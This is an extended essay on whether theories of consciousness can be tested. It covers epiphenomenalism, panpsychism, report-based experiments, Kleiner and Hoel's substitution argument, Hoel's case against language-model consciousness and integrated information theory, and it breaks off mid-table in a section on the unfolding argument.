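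Epiphenomenalists make this claim. G. F. Stout, an opponent, noted in 1931 that if they were right, human bodies would have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism even if nobody had ever had an experience. He found this incredible, as many people do, but it isn't a failed prediction, because epiphenomenalism is consistent with the bridges, speeches and arguments we observe.

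Russellian panpsychists don't change the equations of physics either. If an electron has some very simple experience, it still has the charge and mass physicists say it has, and follows the same path through a magnetic field. A panpsychist could say instead that experience makes some electrons swerve. This would be easy to test in principle, but it would give up the view's main attraction, which is that it leaves physics alone.

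The idealist claim that reality is fundamentally mental may be similarly hard to test by measurement. *Brain-Dependent Dualism* (Whittenberger, 2026) quotes the writer Deepak Chopra, who says that humans cannot "experience, measure, or conceive of a reality devoid of consciousness". If he is right, no measurement could count against his view, because someone always has to experience the result. Whittenberger objects that mental states are strongly correlated with brain states, but idealists who accept ordinary physics expect this correlation too, as do epiphenomenalists. These idealists regard a brain scan as one more orderly pattern within experience.

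Whittenberger's own view, published in *Skeptic* on 28 September 2026, is that there is one substance, energy-matter, and two kinds of process, neuronal and mental. He holds that sufficiently large and complex brains produce minds, and calls this a brute fact that could not have been otherwise. This makes him an unusual dualist, because it implies that zombies are impossible. He hopes a future "brainscope" will provide proof, perhaps using billions of nanobots that attach to neurons and signal wirelessly whenever the neurons fire.

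If the brainscope showed a certain pattern whenever someone saw red and at no other time, Whittenberger would say that the pattern produces the experience of red. Shermer, who equates neural activity with experience, would say that the pattern is the experience. The device would show which activity goes with which experience, but the two men would expect the same recordings from it. Evidence that minds survive the death of the brain would refute Whittenberger's view, but materialists also predict that minds do not survive.

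He also writes that people are natural dualists and that "we think that way because we are that way", which is harder to fit with the rest of his account. If the mental process makes a difference to what he thinks and types, then he is an interactionist, and the brainscope should show neurons firing in ways that other neurons don't explain. If it makes no difference, his neurons would have caused him to type that sentence whether or not dualism was true.

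### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Chalmers faced this difficulty in 1996 by describing his own zombie twin. The twin talks about experience all the time, writes chapters about its mysteries, and says he especially loves deep greens and purples. There must be a physical explanation for this behavior, and it can't mention experience, because the twin has none. Chalmers's brain works in the same way, so the explanation of what Chalmers writes must also be independent of experience, a situation he called "at once delightful and disturbing".

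If experience has no effects, it doesn't cause anyone's judgments about experience, including the judgment that epiphenomenalism is true. Philosophers call this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. Many writers think that Russellian monists face it too, according to *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?* Panpsychists can say that experience is the inner nature of the matter that moves a philosopher's fingers, but matter with the same structure and a different inner nature would have moved them in the same way.

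Yudkowsky thinks the paradox refutes epiphenomenalism. When people attend to their own awareness, they often think "I am aware that I am aware", and they can say it out loud. The awareness certainly seems to have caused the words. He compares experience to a black box that aliens leave in someone's living room. The owner pokes it, gets no reaction, and concludes that it has no effects, but he is wrong because he can see it and feel its weight. If the box had no effects at all, he would never have known it was there.

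An epiphenomenalist has to believe that experience exists, that something else makes philosophers write about it, and that what they write happens to be correct. Yudkowsky regards this match between experience and what philosophers write as an unexplained miracle. He thinks Descartes's theory, in which the soul causes people to talk about it, is simpler, but he rejects that too in favour of materialism.

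Chalmers replied online that these arguments count against epiphenomenalism but not against the possibility of zombies. He takes the zombie argument to show that interactionism, epiphenomenalism or Russellian monism is true, and he doesn't favour epiphenomenalism over the other two. This is a fair correction, but it leaves him to choose between interactionism, which conflicts with causal closure, and Russellian monism, which many think runs into the same paradox.

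Richard Chappell, who does defend epiphenomenalism, replied in the comments that the match is no miracle if a law of nature guarantees that brains like ours come with experience. He argued that we don't call other laws and constants of physics miraculous just because they could have been different. He added that a zombie's words mean nothing, so the zombie isn't mistaken about anything. Chappell's law would ensure that people are right when they say they are conscious, but their saying so still wouldn't be evidence that they are, because they would say it under any other law that left the physics unchanged.

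In *Consciousness Makes a Difference*, the physicist Avshalom Elitzur draws the opposite conclusion from Chappell. He argues that people say they are baffled by experience because they have experience, and that experience must therefore act on the brain. He calls himself a reluctant dualist because he expects this to violate the conservation of energy or another basic law. He also thinks the argument leads to a test. If materialists are right, the belief that experience differs from brain activity is an error. Since errors have causes, neuroscientists should one day find the neural basis of this one, but Elitzur predicts that they won't.

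Elitzur suggests a second test using a computer that can converse as well as a human. The experimenter asks it "What is red?" A machine without experience might only describe light with a wavelength of 700 nanometres. If the computer added that there was something more that it couldn't communicate, Elitzur would conclude that it had experience, provided nobody had programmed it to say so. The test wouldn't work on a machine that had learned from human conversation, since it might only be repeating other people's puzzlement.

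Elitzur offers a proof instead of waiting for these tests. Chalmers can conceive of a duplicate of himself who lacks experience. Elitzur names this duplicate Charmless and asks whether Charmless could conceive of a duplicate who lacks what Charmless has. Elitzur thinks he could not, because Charmless has only perceptions that physical law makes inevitable. On his argument, Chalmers and Charmless are baffled by different things, so a physical explanation of Charmless's bafflement won't explain Chalmers's.

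The proof fails because it gives Charmless a different answer from Chalmers's. If physical laws determine what a brain does next, Charmless, as a physical duplicate of Chalmers, will say yes when Chalmers does. Their answers can differ only if experience acts on Chalmers's brain, which is what Elitzur set out to prove. Chalmers also objects that interactionism doesn't remove the paradox. If something non-physical pushes on neurons, one can describe it entirely by how it pushes, and then conceive of something that pushes in the same way but feels nothing. So even experimenters who found the push would need a further reason to identify its source as experience.

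### Experience as evidence

Chalmers holds that having a red experience itself justifies his belief that he is having one, so he doesn't need his book as evidence that he is conscious. His zombie twin has no such experience and so lacks that justification. On this defence, evidence does constrain non-materialist accounts, because they have to fit the fact of experience, which everyone knows from their own case and not from any instrument.

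Philip Goff, a philosopher who defends panpsychism, argues that a theory should fit both the results of physics and the existence of experience, and that we should choose the simplest theory that does. The only matter whose inner nature any of us knows about is the matter in our own brain, and it involves experience. Goff thinks the simplest guess is that the rest of matter does too.

Identity theorists, epiphenomenalists and panpsychists all expect a person with a certain kind of brain activity to be in pain. Being in pain is therefore evidence against illusionists, who deny that there is pain in the usual sense, but no amount of pain helps us choose among the other three views. Chalmers would object that physics alone doesn't lead anyone to expect pain. Identity theorists can add the claim that pain is a brain process, but the extra claim lowers the prior probability of their view, so the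 choice has to depend on simplicity.

Critics attack both parts of this defence. Illusionists reply that a brain that misrepresents itself would produce the same certainty about experience. Yudkowsky grants that people are conscious, but notes that Chalmers's zombie twin would write the same defence. If epiphenomenalism is true, a purely physical system in Chalmers's head produced the argument without access to the experience that is supposed to justify it. Yudkowsky calls that system "deranged". Chalmers can answer that the justification belongs to him and not to his brain. That may justify his own belief, but it gives his readers no reason to share it, because they have only his book, which the physical system produced.

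On grounds of simplicity, Yudkowsky ranks epiphenomenalism last because of its miracles, while Goff ranks panpsychism first because it posits one kind of stuff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Russellian monists also have a brute fact, since they can't explain why some inner natures give rise to experience when others that play the same role don't. The two sides are counting different things, and there is no agreed way to weigh an extra law against an extra kind of property. Simplicity may be a good reason to prefer one of these accounts, but the people who appeal to it haven't yet moved closer to agreement.

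### Why people say that consciousness is puzzling

Scientists can investigate a related question, which Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, calls the meta-problem. This is the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is a piece of behaviour. If all behaviour has a physical explanation, this does too, which makes the meta-problem one of the easy problems. Chalmers proposes that psychologists survey people's intuitions, neuroscientists look for the mechanisms behind them, and programmers build systems that make similar reports.

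Chalmers sketched one possible mechanism in 1996. A machine that recognises a red tricycle may have no information about how it does so. When someone asks how it knows the colour, it can only answer that the tricycle just looks red. If it can reflect, it may start to wonder why red looks that way.

Illusionists hope that a full explanation of this kind would dissolve the hard problem, because it would account for the belief in experience without mentioning experience. Chalmers says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist, but he doesn't think explaining the belief explains the experience. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main positions can account for what people say, and that there is no way to decide which account is correct. This seems right for the positions that leave physics unchanged, but it is too pessimistic about interactionists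 like Elitzur. If neuroscientists traced the whole process from seeing a tricycle to complaining about the hard problem and found no gap, that would be evidence against interactionism.

It isn't clear how many people share the puzzlement. Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* describes a 2018 study in which Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked people whether science would one day fully explain various phenomena. The more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less confident people were that it would. Even so, the average answer leaned toward yes for the great majority of items.

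Díaz ran four online surveys. In the first, he told 58 people that neuroscientists had found activity in one small brain region whenever anyone felt pain, and that its exact location determined whether the pain throbbed or stabbed. Of these, 81 per cent agreed that the activity fully explains pain, and 79 per cent that pain is just that activity. They gave similar answers about water and H2O. A second survey, of 64 people, produced nearly the same percentages for pain, even though some of them read no scientific background.

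The wording mattered more when Díaz told another 60 people that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relation between them is controversial. Agreement fell to 47 per cent for the first statement and 57 per cent for the second. In the last and largest survey, of 119 people, he combined four questions into a single score, on which 41 per cent leaned towards thinking there is a problem, 48 per cent leaned the other way, and the rest were in the middle.

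Díaz concludes that such intuitions are not widespread, but that understates a figure of 41 per cent. He has better evidence that most people don't come up with the problem unprompted, at least about pain, the only experience he asked about. He also found that people who thought poorly of the science were more likely to see a problem, and infers that they doubt the science rather than having any special difficulty with consciousness.

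The influence could run the other way, with people who already think that pain can't be brain activity distrusting scientists who seem to say it is. Díaz checked whether attention to one's own experience could explain the link and found no sign that it did. But he measured that attention by asking people to rate statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential". Someone could disagree with that statement and still know exactly what pain feels like.

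## The laboratory experiment: why it reaches reports and not experience

Most experiments on consciousness depend on someone pressing a button, and a zombie would press the same buttons as its conscious twin. In a common design, a picture of a face appears on a screen for about a sixtieth of a second, followed by a jumble of shapes called a mask. People usually say they saw no face if the mask follows almost at once, but say they saw one if it comes a tenth of a second later. At a delay in between, the same person sometimes sees the face and sometimes doesn't, although the screen shows the same thing each time. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity during each trial, and the participant then presses "seen" or "unseen". Researchers look for differences between the recordings from the "seen" and "unseen" trials.

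Theories of consciousness disagree about which differences matter. According to global workspace theory, people experience whatever the brain broadcasts widely enough for memory, planning and speech to use. Its supporters expect ignition, a sudden surge of activity across distant brain regions, when someone sees the face. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks signals that loop back from later visual areas to earlier ones are enough. Suppose on one trial the electrodes pick up the loops but no ignition, and the participant presses "unseen". Workspace theory implies she had no experience of a face, which matches her report. Lamme's theory implies she had one and didn't report it.

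In *Falsification and consciousness* (2021), Kleiner and Hoel distinguish two kinds of data from such a trial. The brain recordings are prediction data, because researchers feed them into a theory to predict what the person experienced. The button press is inference data, from which the experimenter infers the experience without relying on the theory. Researchers can check whether the prediction and the inference agree, but not whether either matches the experience, because no instrument recorded it.

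"Unseen" could mean that the participant experienced no face, that she saw something too faint to call a face, or that she saw a face and forgot it before pressing the button. The experimenter can ask her to guess whether the picture showed a face or a house. People often guess better than chance on trials they call unseen. Researchers disagree about whether this is unconscious perception or weak experience, and the guesses don't settle the question because they are also only button presses.

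### Measuring without asking

Asking for a report also changes the brain activity that researchers want to study. Someone who has to press a button must decide, remember and move, so some of the activity on "seen" trials may come from those tasks rather than from seeing. No-report methods replace the button with an involuntary bodily sign. In one version, researchers show one eye a pattern moving left and the other eye a pattern moving right. People see one pattern for a few seconds and then the other, and their eyes drift in the direction of the one they see. The researchers first ask people to report each switch, confirm that the eye movements match the reports, and then use the eye movements alone to track the switches.

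When Frässle and colleagues did this in 2014, much of the frontal brain activity that had accompanied reported switches went away. This suggested that the activity had more to do with reporting than with seeing, which helps in choosing between Lamme and the workspace theorists. The result isn't decisive, because people may notice a switch and think about it even when nobody asks them to report it.

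Researchers trust the eye movements only because they once matched what people said. If a person's eyes drifted left when she would have said the pattern was moving right, the method couldn't show which to believe. Kleiner and Hoel therefore count eye movements as inference data too. They also include an experimenter's assumption that someone shown a red square sees red.

### The perfect experiment

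In 2011 Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett argued that no improvement in technique could make a theory that separates experience from function testable. They imagined what they called a perfect experiment, in which future surgeons isolate the part of a patient's brain that processes colour. When the patient looks at a red apple, this area responds just as it did before the surgery, but the rest of his brain can't use the result. He says that he sees no colour, and he can't sort red apples from green ones by colour.

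Lamme's theory, like any other that takes the right local activity to be enough for experience, implies that the patient may still be experiencing red. Cohen and Dennett objected that nothing could support this claim, because the patient sincerely denies it and further recordings would show only that the colour area is active, which everyone already accepts. They concluded that science cannot test such theories, and that researchers should explain experience through the functions that go with it.

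Ned Block, who believes people experience more than they can report, starts from healthy people instead. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all or nearly all of the letters but could name only about four. When a tone just after the letters disappeared told them which row to name, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Block infers that people experience nearly all the letters in detail and that limited memory stops them from reporting more than a few. If brain recordings also fit this account, he thinks it may be the best explanation of all the evidence. Scientists could then apply it to people who can't report, much as physicists use general relativity to describe the inside of a black hole.

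This is a reasonable way to argue for something unobservable, but Sperling's experiment supports it only weakly. Cohen and Dennett can reply that people experience twelve vaguely letter-like shapes, and that the tone brings the details of one row into experience. People could also have reported any of the letters if the tone had come in time, while nothing in the patient's brain can use his red. Cases where experience and availability occur together can't show whether experience can occur without availability.

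### Kleiner and Hoel's substitution argument

Kleiner, who works on mathematical models of consciousness, and Hoel, a neuroscientist, put the whole procedure into mathematical form. Let P be the set of physical systems that experimenters could have tested, in all their possible states. Let O be the set of datasets they could have recorded, and E the set of experiences that a theory allows for. Three maps connect these sets:

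obs: P → O

pred: O → E

inf: O → E

The map obs takes a physical system to the data that measuring it can produce. The map pred applies a theory to the brain recordings in a dataset o, and gives the set of experiences that the theory allows. This set may have several members if the recordings are noisy or the theory is vague. The map inf gives the one experience that the experimenter infers from the report. There is a falsification at o if

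inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

This means the experience the experimenter infers isn't one of those the theory predicts. In the masking trial described above, inf(o) is "no face", but pred(o) under Lamme's theory contains only "face". Either his theory or the inference from the button press must be wrong.

An example can illustrate how Kleiner and Hoel turn this into a general problem. Suppose that, under some theory, experience requires feedback loops, and that two devices each have a camera and a button. Device A processes pictures in a network with loops. Device B has no loops, but engineers have wired it to press its button for exactly the same pictures as A.

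| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data | Loops | No loops |
| Report when the camera faces a picture | "Seen" | "Seen" |
| Inferred experience | A picture | A picture |
| Predicted experience | A picture | None |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Swapping A for B leaves the report unchanged.
2. The experimenter infers experience from reports, so she must infer the same experience in both.
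3. The theory makes predictions about A and B that have nothing in common.
4. A single inferred experience can't fit both predictions, so there is a falsification for at least one device.

If the experimenter infers that B sees a picture, the theory is wrong about B. If she decides that "seen" indicates no experience at all, it is wrong about A. (Critics of integrated information theory had already used a pair like this in what they called the unfolding argument, and Kleiner and Hoel treat that argument as a special case.)

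One such pair might only show that this report is misleading. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a suitable pair exists for every possible report if two conditions hold. The theory must be minimally informative, which means that for each prediction it makes, it also makes an incompatible one from different data. The prediction and inference data must also be independent, so that the internal data can vary in any way while the report stays the same. It follows that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already falsified. Nobody has to build device B, because it is enough that someone could have tested it.

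The proof is sound, but it gives a button press by B the same weight as one by a person. Suppose an experimenter gives the feedback theory a probability of 0.5, as in the earlier electrode example, but gives only 0.1 to the assumption that B's "seen" is a sign of experience. When B presses "seen", the same arithmetic lowers the theory's probability only to about 0.47. If she gave the assumption 0.95, as she might for a person's "seen", the theory's probability would fall to about 0.05.

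Kleiner and Hoel reject relying on human reports alone. Researchers already study octopuses, and it would be odd if a complex animal's acting as if in pain could never count against a theory that denied it was in pain. This is a good reason to give animal behaviour some weight, but engineers designed B to copy A's outputs, so its behaviour is weaker evidence than an octopus's. Kleiner and Hoel add that magnetic stimulation might change what happens inside a human brain without changing the person's reports. It might, but someone would have to find such a change, and the theory would then fail because of an experiment, not a proof.

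Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, objects that different internal data need not lead to different predictions. He discusses two circuits that control a tollbooth by counting in a cycle of eight. Only one has feedback, and they use different strings of zeros and ones for the same count, such as 100 in one and 111 in the other. A functionalist who cares only about the role a state plays will predict the same experience, if any, in both circuits, so swapping them doesn't count against her theory. Kleiner and Hoel's theorem still holds, because their definition of independence requires that any internal data could accompany any report, and Ganesh's functionalist denies that this condition is met.

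### Theories that can't conflict with reports

The functionalist then faces the other half of Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma, where the data are strictly dependent, meaning that the report determines the prediction data. In the simplest case, a behaviourist claims that seeing a face is nothing more than pressing a button marked "seen" or behaving in similar ways. Her prediction and the experimenter's inference both come from the button press, so they agree whatever the participant does.

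Kleiner and Hoel prove that any theory that implies strict dependence is either already falsified or empirically unfalsifiable. A badly constructed theory of this kind might conflict with some inference, but anyone could discover that from a list of the possible reports, without running an experiment. If the list shows no conflict, no experiment will produce one.

They suggest that this may also apply to global workspace theory, if its supporters mean that experience simply is availability for report. The version that predicts ignition looks testable, though, because the electrodes could record no ignition when people press "seen".

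Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that Ganesh's kind of functionalism is strictly dependent. He asks us to compare the program a system runs with the shortest program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A theory that treats the two programs differently is open to the substitution argument. If it treats them alike, only the inputs and outputs matter, and the experimenter also infers experience from these.

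Whether Hoel is right depends on how much behaviour counts as a report. A state's functional role involves what the system would do in every possible situation, and one button press reveals very little of that. If a participant presses the wrong key and corrects herself a second later, a functionalist can say that the first press was a mistake. The experimenter's data would completely determine the functionalist's prediction only if they included everything the system would ever do, and no experimenter has such data. Hoel can answer that collecting more data would only bring the prediction and the inference closer together.

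This would not have troubled Dennett, who thought a theory had nothing further to get right. A blog post, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, defends this sort of view with an analogy to Victorian scientists who study ghosts. One group holds that there are no ghosts and that psychology explains what mediums report. Their theory still makes falsifiable predictions about when mediums will report a presence and how they will describe it. Illusionists can likewise test their answers to the meta-problem, though success wouldn't persuade Chalmers.

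### Two ways out

Kleiner and Hoel see two ways to avoid the dilemma. One is what they call lenient dependency, where the report limits what the internal data can be without fully determining them. In 2021, they knew of no theory or testing method that met this description.

The other is to give up causal closure. Both the brain recordings and the button press in their framework depend only on the state of the physical system, so there is no arrow from E to O. If experience changes what neurons do, beyond what one would expect from a full physical description, then a theory can make predictions about the neurons themselves. For example, if an interactionist says that the mind raises the firing rate of a particular neuron, an experimenter can check whether the rate rises without first deciding whose reports to trust. Interactionism, which most neuroscientists reject, therefore avoids a problem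 that affects the theories they work on.

Hoel's paper, first posted in December 2025, uses the dilemma to argue that language models such as the original GPT-4 are not conscious. In principle, one could replace such a model with a giant lookup table that lists a reply to every possible input. Hoel thinks that only a trivial theory, whose predictions can never differ from the experimenter's inferences, could count the table as conscious. The substitution argument rules out any theory that counts the model as conscious but not the table, since both give the same replies. He thinks the argument may not apply to people, because they learn continually and a fixed table can't copy that. A deployed model, however, stays the same and processes the whole conversation again before each reply. *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* objects that he assumes illusionism and interactionist dualism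 are false. In the comments, apparently, Hoel himself replies that language models wouldn't be conscious on those views either. Another blog post, *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that even a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy couldn't build the table. The weakest step is Hoel's openly stated assumption that trivial theories are false, since otherwise there would be no scientifically informative theory of consciousness. That would be disappointing, but it isn't evidence that a trivial theory is false. At most, he has shown that no testable theory could count these models as conscious.

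### What ends up on the hard disk

In *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) argue more broadly that no experiment can distinguish between any two theories of consciousness that obey causal closure, whether or not the theories are materialist.

Their argument starts from the fact that researchers have to store or transmit their results before they can analyse them. A hard disk holds data in tiny regions, each magnetised in one of two directions. Two copies of a disk can't hold different data unless at least one region differs. The same goes for ink on paper, the sound of a spoken word and the brief signal in the cable from the "seen" button. Physical events therefore determine the result of every experiment, including those in which people report their own experience.

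A theory obeys closure, in Kleiner and Hartmann's sense, if it doesn't change what natural science says about physical events. This includes what science will say in future, so the theory can't exploit gaps in present knowledge. Any two theories that obey closure therefore agree about the events on the disk, and so allow the same data in every experiment. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that closure is "unscientific", because it would make experiments useless for choosing between theories.

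Workspace theorists and Lamme can all accept closure, and an experiment can still count against one of their theories. If workspace theorists say that ignition accompanies every "seen" press, and the electrodes record many such presses without ignition, that is evidence against their theory. The theorem seems to rule this out but doesn't, because a theory that is wrong about brain events posits events that a complete science wouldn't include, and so doesn't obey closure as Kleiner and Hartmann define it. They partly concede the point when they discuss theories on which brain events follow from physical laws but are too complex to predict. They accept that such a theory can get brain events wrong and that an experiment could reveal the mistake.

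The theorem does apply to any disagreement that remains once people agree on every brain event. Suppose everyone accepts that a trial produced loops, no ignition and an "unseen" press. Lamme can still say that the loops were an experience of a face, and workspace theorists can still deny it. The data can't settle this unless both sides also share an assumption, such as that people can usually tell what they are experiencing. With that assumption, workspace theorists should expect "seen" presses to go with ignition, and Lamme should expect them to go with loops. These predictions about physical events differ, so an experiment can show that one is false.

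This is more or less how researchers proceed, and it works as long as everyone accepts the assumption. But Lamme can say that people are poor judges of briefly masked pictures. Sober required people to have reasons for their auxiliary assumptions that don't depend on the theory under test. It is hard to see what reasons they could have here that don't rest on other reports.

Calling closure unscientific is therefore too strong, because finding the neurons that interactionists expect would refute closure. Kleiner and Hartmann's argument does count against the common belief that materialists depend less on untested assumptions about reports. Materialists need such assumptions to say which brain process is the experience, as much as epiphenomenalists need them to say which process causes the experience.

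### Thermometers and consciousness meters

Scientists solved a similar problem with temperature, but Kleiner and Hoel think the two cases are different. A physicist who believes that temperature depends on the average kinetic energy of molecules can measure that energy and then measure the temperature separately, with a thermometer. In their view, the thermometer reading depends on the temperature, while the button press depends on the brain and not on the experience.

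Ganesh replies that the thermometer reading depends on the moving molecules too. Levine noted that people understand heat as whatever makes mercury expand and has similar effects. *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* explains that the button is therefore different only if experience is something beyond whatever causes reports and has no effect on them. An identity theorist instead thinks the experience is a brain process that helps to move the finger, so the press depends on the experience as the mercury depends on the temperature, though she still has to find out which brain process it is.

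McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, describes how physicists made thermometers without a finished theory of heat. At first people could judge temperature only by touch. They noticed that fluids expanded when the fluids felt hotter, and guessed that one property caused both the feeling and the expansion. This let them build instruments that could measure the temperature of things too hot to touch. Eventually they trusted the instruments over touch when the two disagreed. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before it even though no stage is certain.

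Some researchers hope to do the same for consciousness. They start with healthy adults, whose reports almost everyone trusts in easy cases, and look for abilities that come and go with reported experience. For example, people who report seeing a stimulus can override an automatic response it has primed, and they soon notice when a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish had these abilities, and masking removed them as it does in people, this would be some evidence that fish have experiences.

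The method could also correct people's reports. When people who report mental images imagine things, their pupils tend to change size, and frightening stories affect them more than they affect people who report none. If someone reported images but showed none of these signs, researchers would have some reason to doubt the report.

McKilliam worries most that researchers who start from different assumptions may never agree. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess correctly what is there. The philosopher Matthias Michel thinks their reports are a good reason to distrust measures based on correct guesses. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks they have weak conscious vision but are reluctant to call it seeing. Michel's approach might lead researchers to a meter that tracks global availability,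 and Phillips's to one that tracks the processing of visual information.

McKilliam compares this to Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. One guesses a value x, follows the slope of the curve at that point down to zero, and uses the result as the next guess:

next guess = x − f(x)/f′(x)

When Newton's method is used to find where a curve crosses zero, a rough first guess is usually good enough if the curve crosses only once. But x² − 1 is zero at both 1 and −1. Someone who starts at 2 gets 1.25 and then 1.025, while someone who starts at −2 gets −1.25 and then −1.025. Both grow more confident as they converge on different answers. Temperature turned out to be a single property, so early disagreements about it didn't matter much in the end. But the brain broadcasts information, monitors itself and processes sensory input, and researchers could make steady progress on each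 of these without learning which of them is experience.

McKilliam is nevertheless fairly optimistic, and the blindsight dispute could still narrow if other signs of consciousness mostly matched either the reports or the guesses. A consciousness meter that everyone trusted would help doctors with patients who can't speak, but like Whittenberger's brainscope, it wouldn't show whether experience is physical. An interactionist could also use it to decide when and where to look for neurons that fire without a sufficient physical cause.

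## Integrated information theory: a theory accused of being untestable

Using a consciousness meter on a fish or a machine would require a theory of what the meter measures. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004, gives a formula for the amount of experience in any physical system, including systems that can't report anything. It is among the most precise theories in the field and one of the two best known, but more than 100 academics have called it pseudoscience.

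### From experience to Φ

Tononi and his colleagues start from experience and work towards the physical system that has it, whereas most neuroscientists start from the brain and look for whatever accompanies experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, begin with the claim that experience exists, which they think nobody can coherently deny, since doubting is itself an experience. They list five axioms, properties they believe every conceivable experience has. From each axiom they infer a postulate, a matching property that a physical system needs in order to be conscious. Their example of an experience is that of a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and her own body.

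| Axiom | In the bedroom | Postulate about the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for the person who has it. | Its units affect one another, and not only things outside. |
| Information | The wall is white and no other way. | Its present state picks out a particular past and future state. |
| Integration | She doesn't experience the left side of the room separately from the right. | It does this as a whole, and no division into parts does the same. |
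| Exclusion | She experiences the scene in front of her, but not the wall behind her head. | It has a definite border. |
| Composition | The body is on the bed and the bed is in the room. | Groups of its units have causes and effects that can overlap. |

Someone could accept all five axioms and reject the postulates, because the step from axioms to postulates is what the theory's proponents call an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic to the theory, also concede in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that introspection doesn't make the exclusion axiom obvious.

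To get a number out of the postulates, take a network of units that are each either on or off. Imagine cutting it into parts by replacing the signals between them with random noise, and ask how much worse the present state then predicts the next one. If the intact network gives its next state a probability p, and the cut network gives the same state a probability q, the cost of the cut in bits is

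p × log₂(p / q)

The theory does a matching calculation for the state just before and uses the smaller of the two results. The integrated information of the network, written φ (small phi), is roughly the difference made by the cut that matters least. If a network consists of two independent halves, φ is zero, because cutting between them changes nothing. Where sets of units overlap, only the set with the highest φ is conscious. Φ (capital phi) is the sum of the φ values of the groups of units inside that set and of the relations between those groups.

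According to the theory, Φ is the quantity of consciousness, and the pattern of groups and relations is what the experience is like. IIT's supporters have used such patterns to explain why visual experience feels spread out in space, which they attribute to neurons connected in a grid, and why time seems to flow. Barrett and colleagues count this as a real achievement because no other major theory offers anything comparable.

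Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, adds that IIT explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. The cerebellum's neurons form separate modules, and signals mostly pass through them in one direction. The theory's most useful result is a clinical measure called the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The response is reliably simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake, and doctors have used the index to assess patients with brain injuries.

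However, the index does not measure Φ directly. Barrett and colleagues compare it to using a country's economic output as a stand-in for its standard of living. They also argue that Φ has no defined value for a brain, because the formula needs the probability of the next state given only the present one, and under typical ways of modelling a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones. Researchers have computed Φ only for toy networks, typically of three to six units. The index therefore supports the general idea that consciousness goes with activity that is both varied and unified, which workspace theorists can also accept, but it provides very little evidence for or against the formula.

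### Silent circuits and the meaning of "physical"

φ depends on how units would respond to signals, whether or not any of them is active at the moment. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that some very simple networks, including flat grids of logic gates, can have as high a Φ as anyone likes if they are large enough. Tononi agreed. The gates can all be switched off and Φ will still be high. Critics have compared this to giving the circuit a soul.

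Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid's experience would be nearly empty. IIT implies that it would be an experience of blank space, without objects or even a sense of time, and it would never change. This makes the conclusion less strange, but it sits awkwardly with the theory's own statement that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. Kleiner and Hoel make a better point in the theory's defence, which is that a counterintuitive prediction isn't a false one. Nobody has any independent way to find out whether the grid feels something. (That also means nobody can count the grid as a success.)

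Like a soul, the grid's experience would be invisible from outside. But the comparison also misleads, because an interactionist's soul changes what neurons do, whereas tests of every gate in the grid would show exactly the behaviour an engineer expects. Φ is calculated from the ordinary physical behaviour of the parts, so it can't conflict with that behaviour.

IIT's proponents describe a position that is neither clearly materialist nor clearly non-materialist. They assume "operational physicalism", but by "physical" they mean only what people can observe and manipulate. To exist physically, in their sense, is to be able to take and make a difference. They hold that people infer the physical world from within experience, and they call the existence of experience "the starting point for everything, including logic and physics". They also deny that an experience and its causal structure are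 two separate things. A materialist could accept that identity, but not the claim that experience comes first. Because the theory takes experience as fundamental, this report classes it as non-materialist, though its proponents might well object.

IIT also implies a kind of panpsychism. According to Barrett and colleagues, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any time, so conscious systems fill all of space, though most would have almost no experience. Unlike the Russellian panpsychists, IIT's developers think causes and effects leave no need for a hidden inner nature of matter.

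### Unrolling a loop

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that what they call causal structure theories are either false or unscientific. These theories hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system are wired together. They include integrated information theory and Lamme's theory that consciousness requires feedback loops.

To see the problem, suppose a network has to track whether it has received an odd number of ones. It has two units, A and B, both initially off. A switches on if the new input is a one or B is on, but not both. B copies A's state on the next clock tick and sends it back to A. Inputs arrive on every second tick, and B's state after each input is the network's answer.

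Unrolling the loop over three inputs replaces A and B with a row of three gates. The first gate passes on the first input. The second switches on if exactly one of the first gate and the second input is on, and the third does the same with the second gate and the third input. No gate sends a signal back. If the inputs are one, zero, one, the two devices behave as follows.

| Inputs so far | Number of ones | Answer from the loop | Answer from the row of gates |
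|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd | B on | First gate on |
| 1, 0 | Odd | B on | Second gate on |
| 1, 0, 1 | Even | B off | Third gate off |

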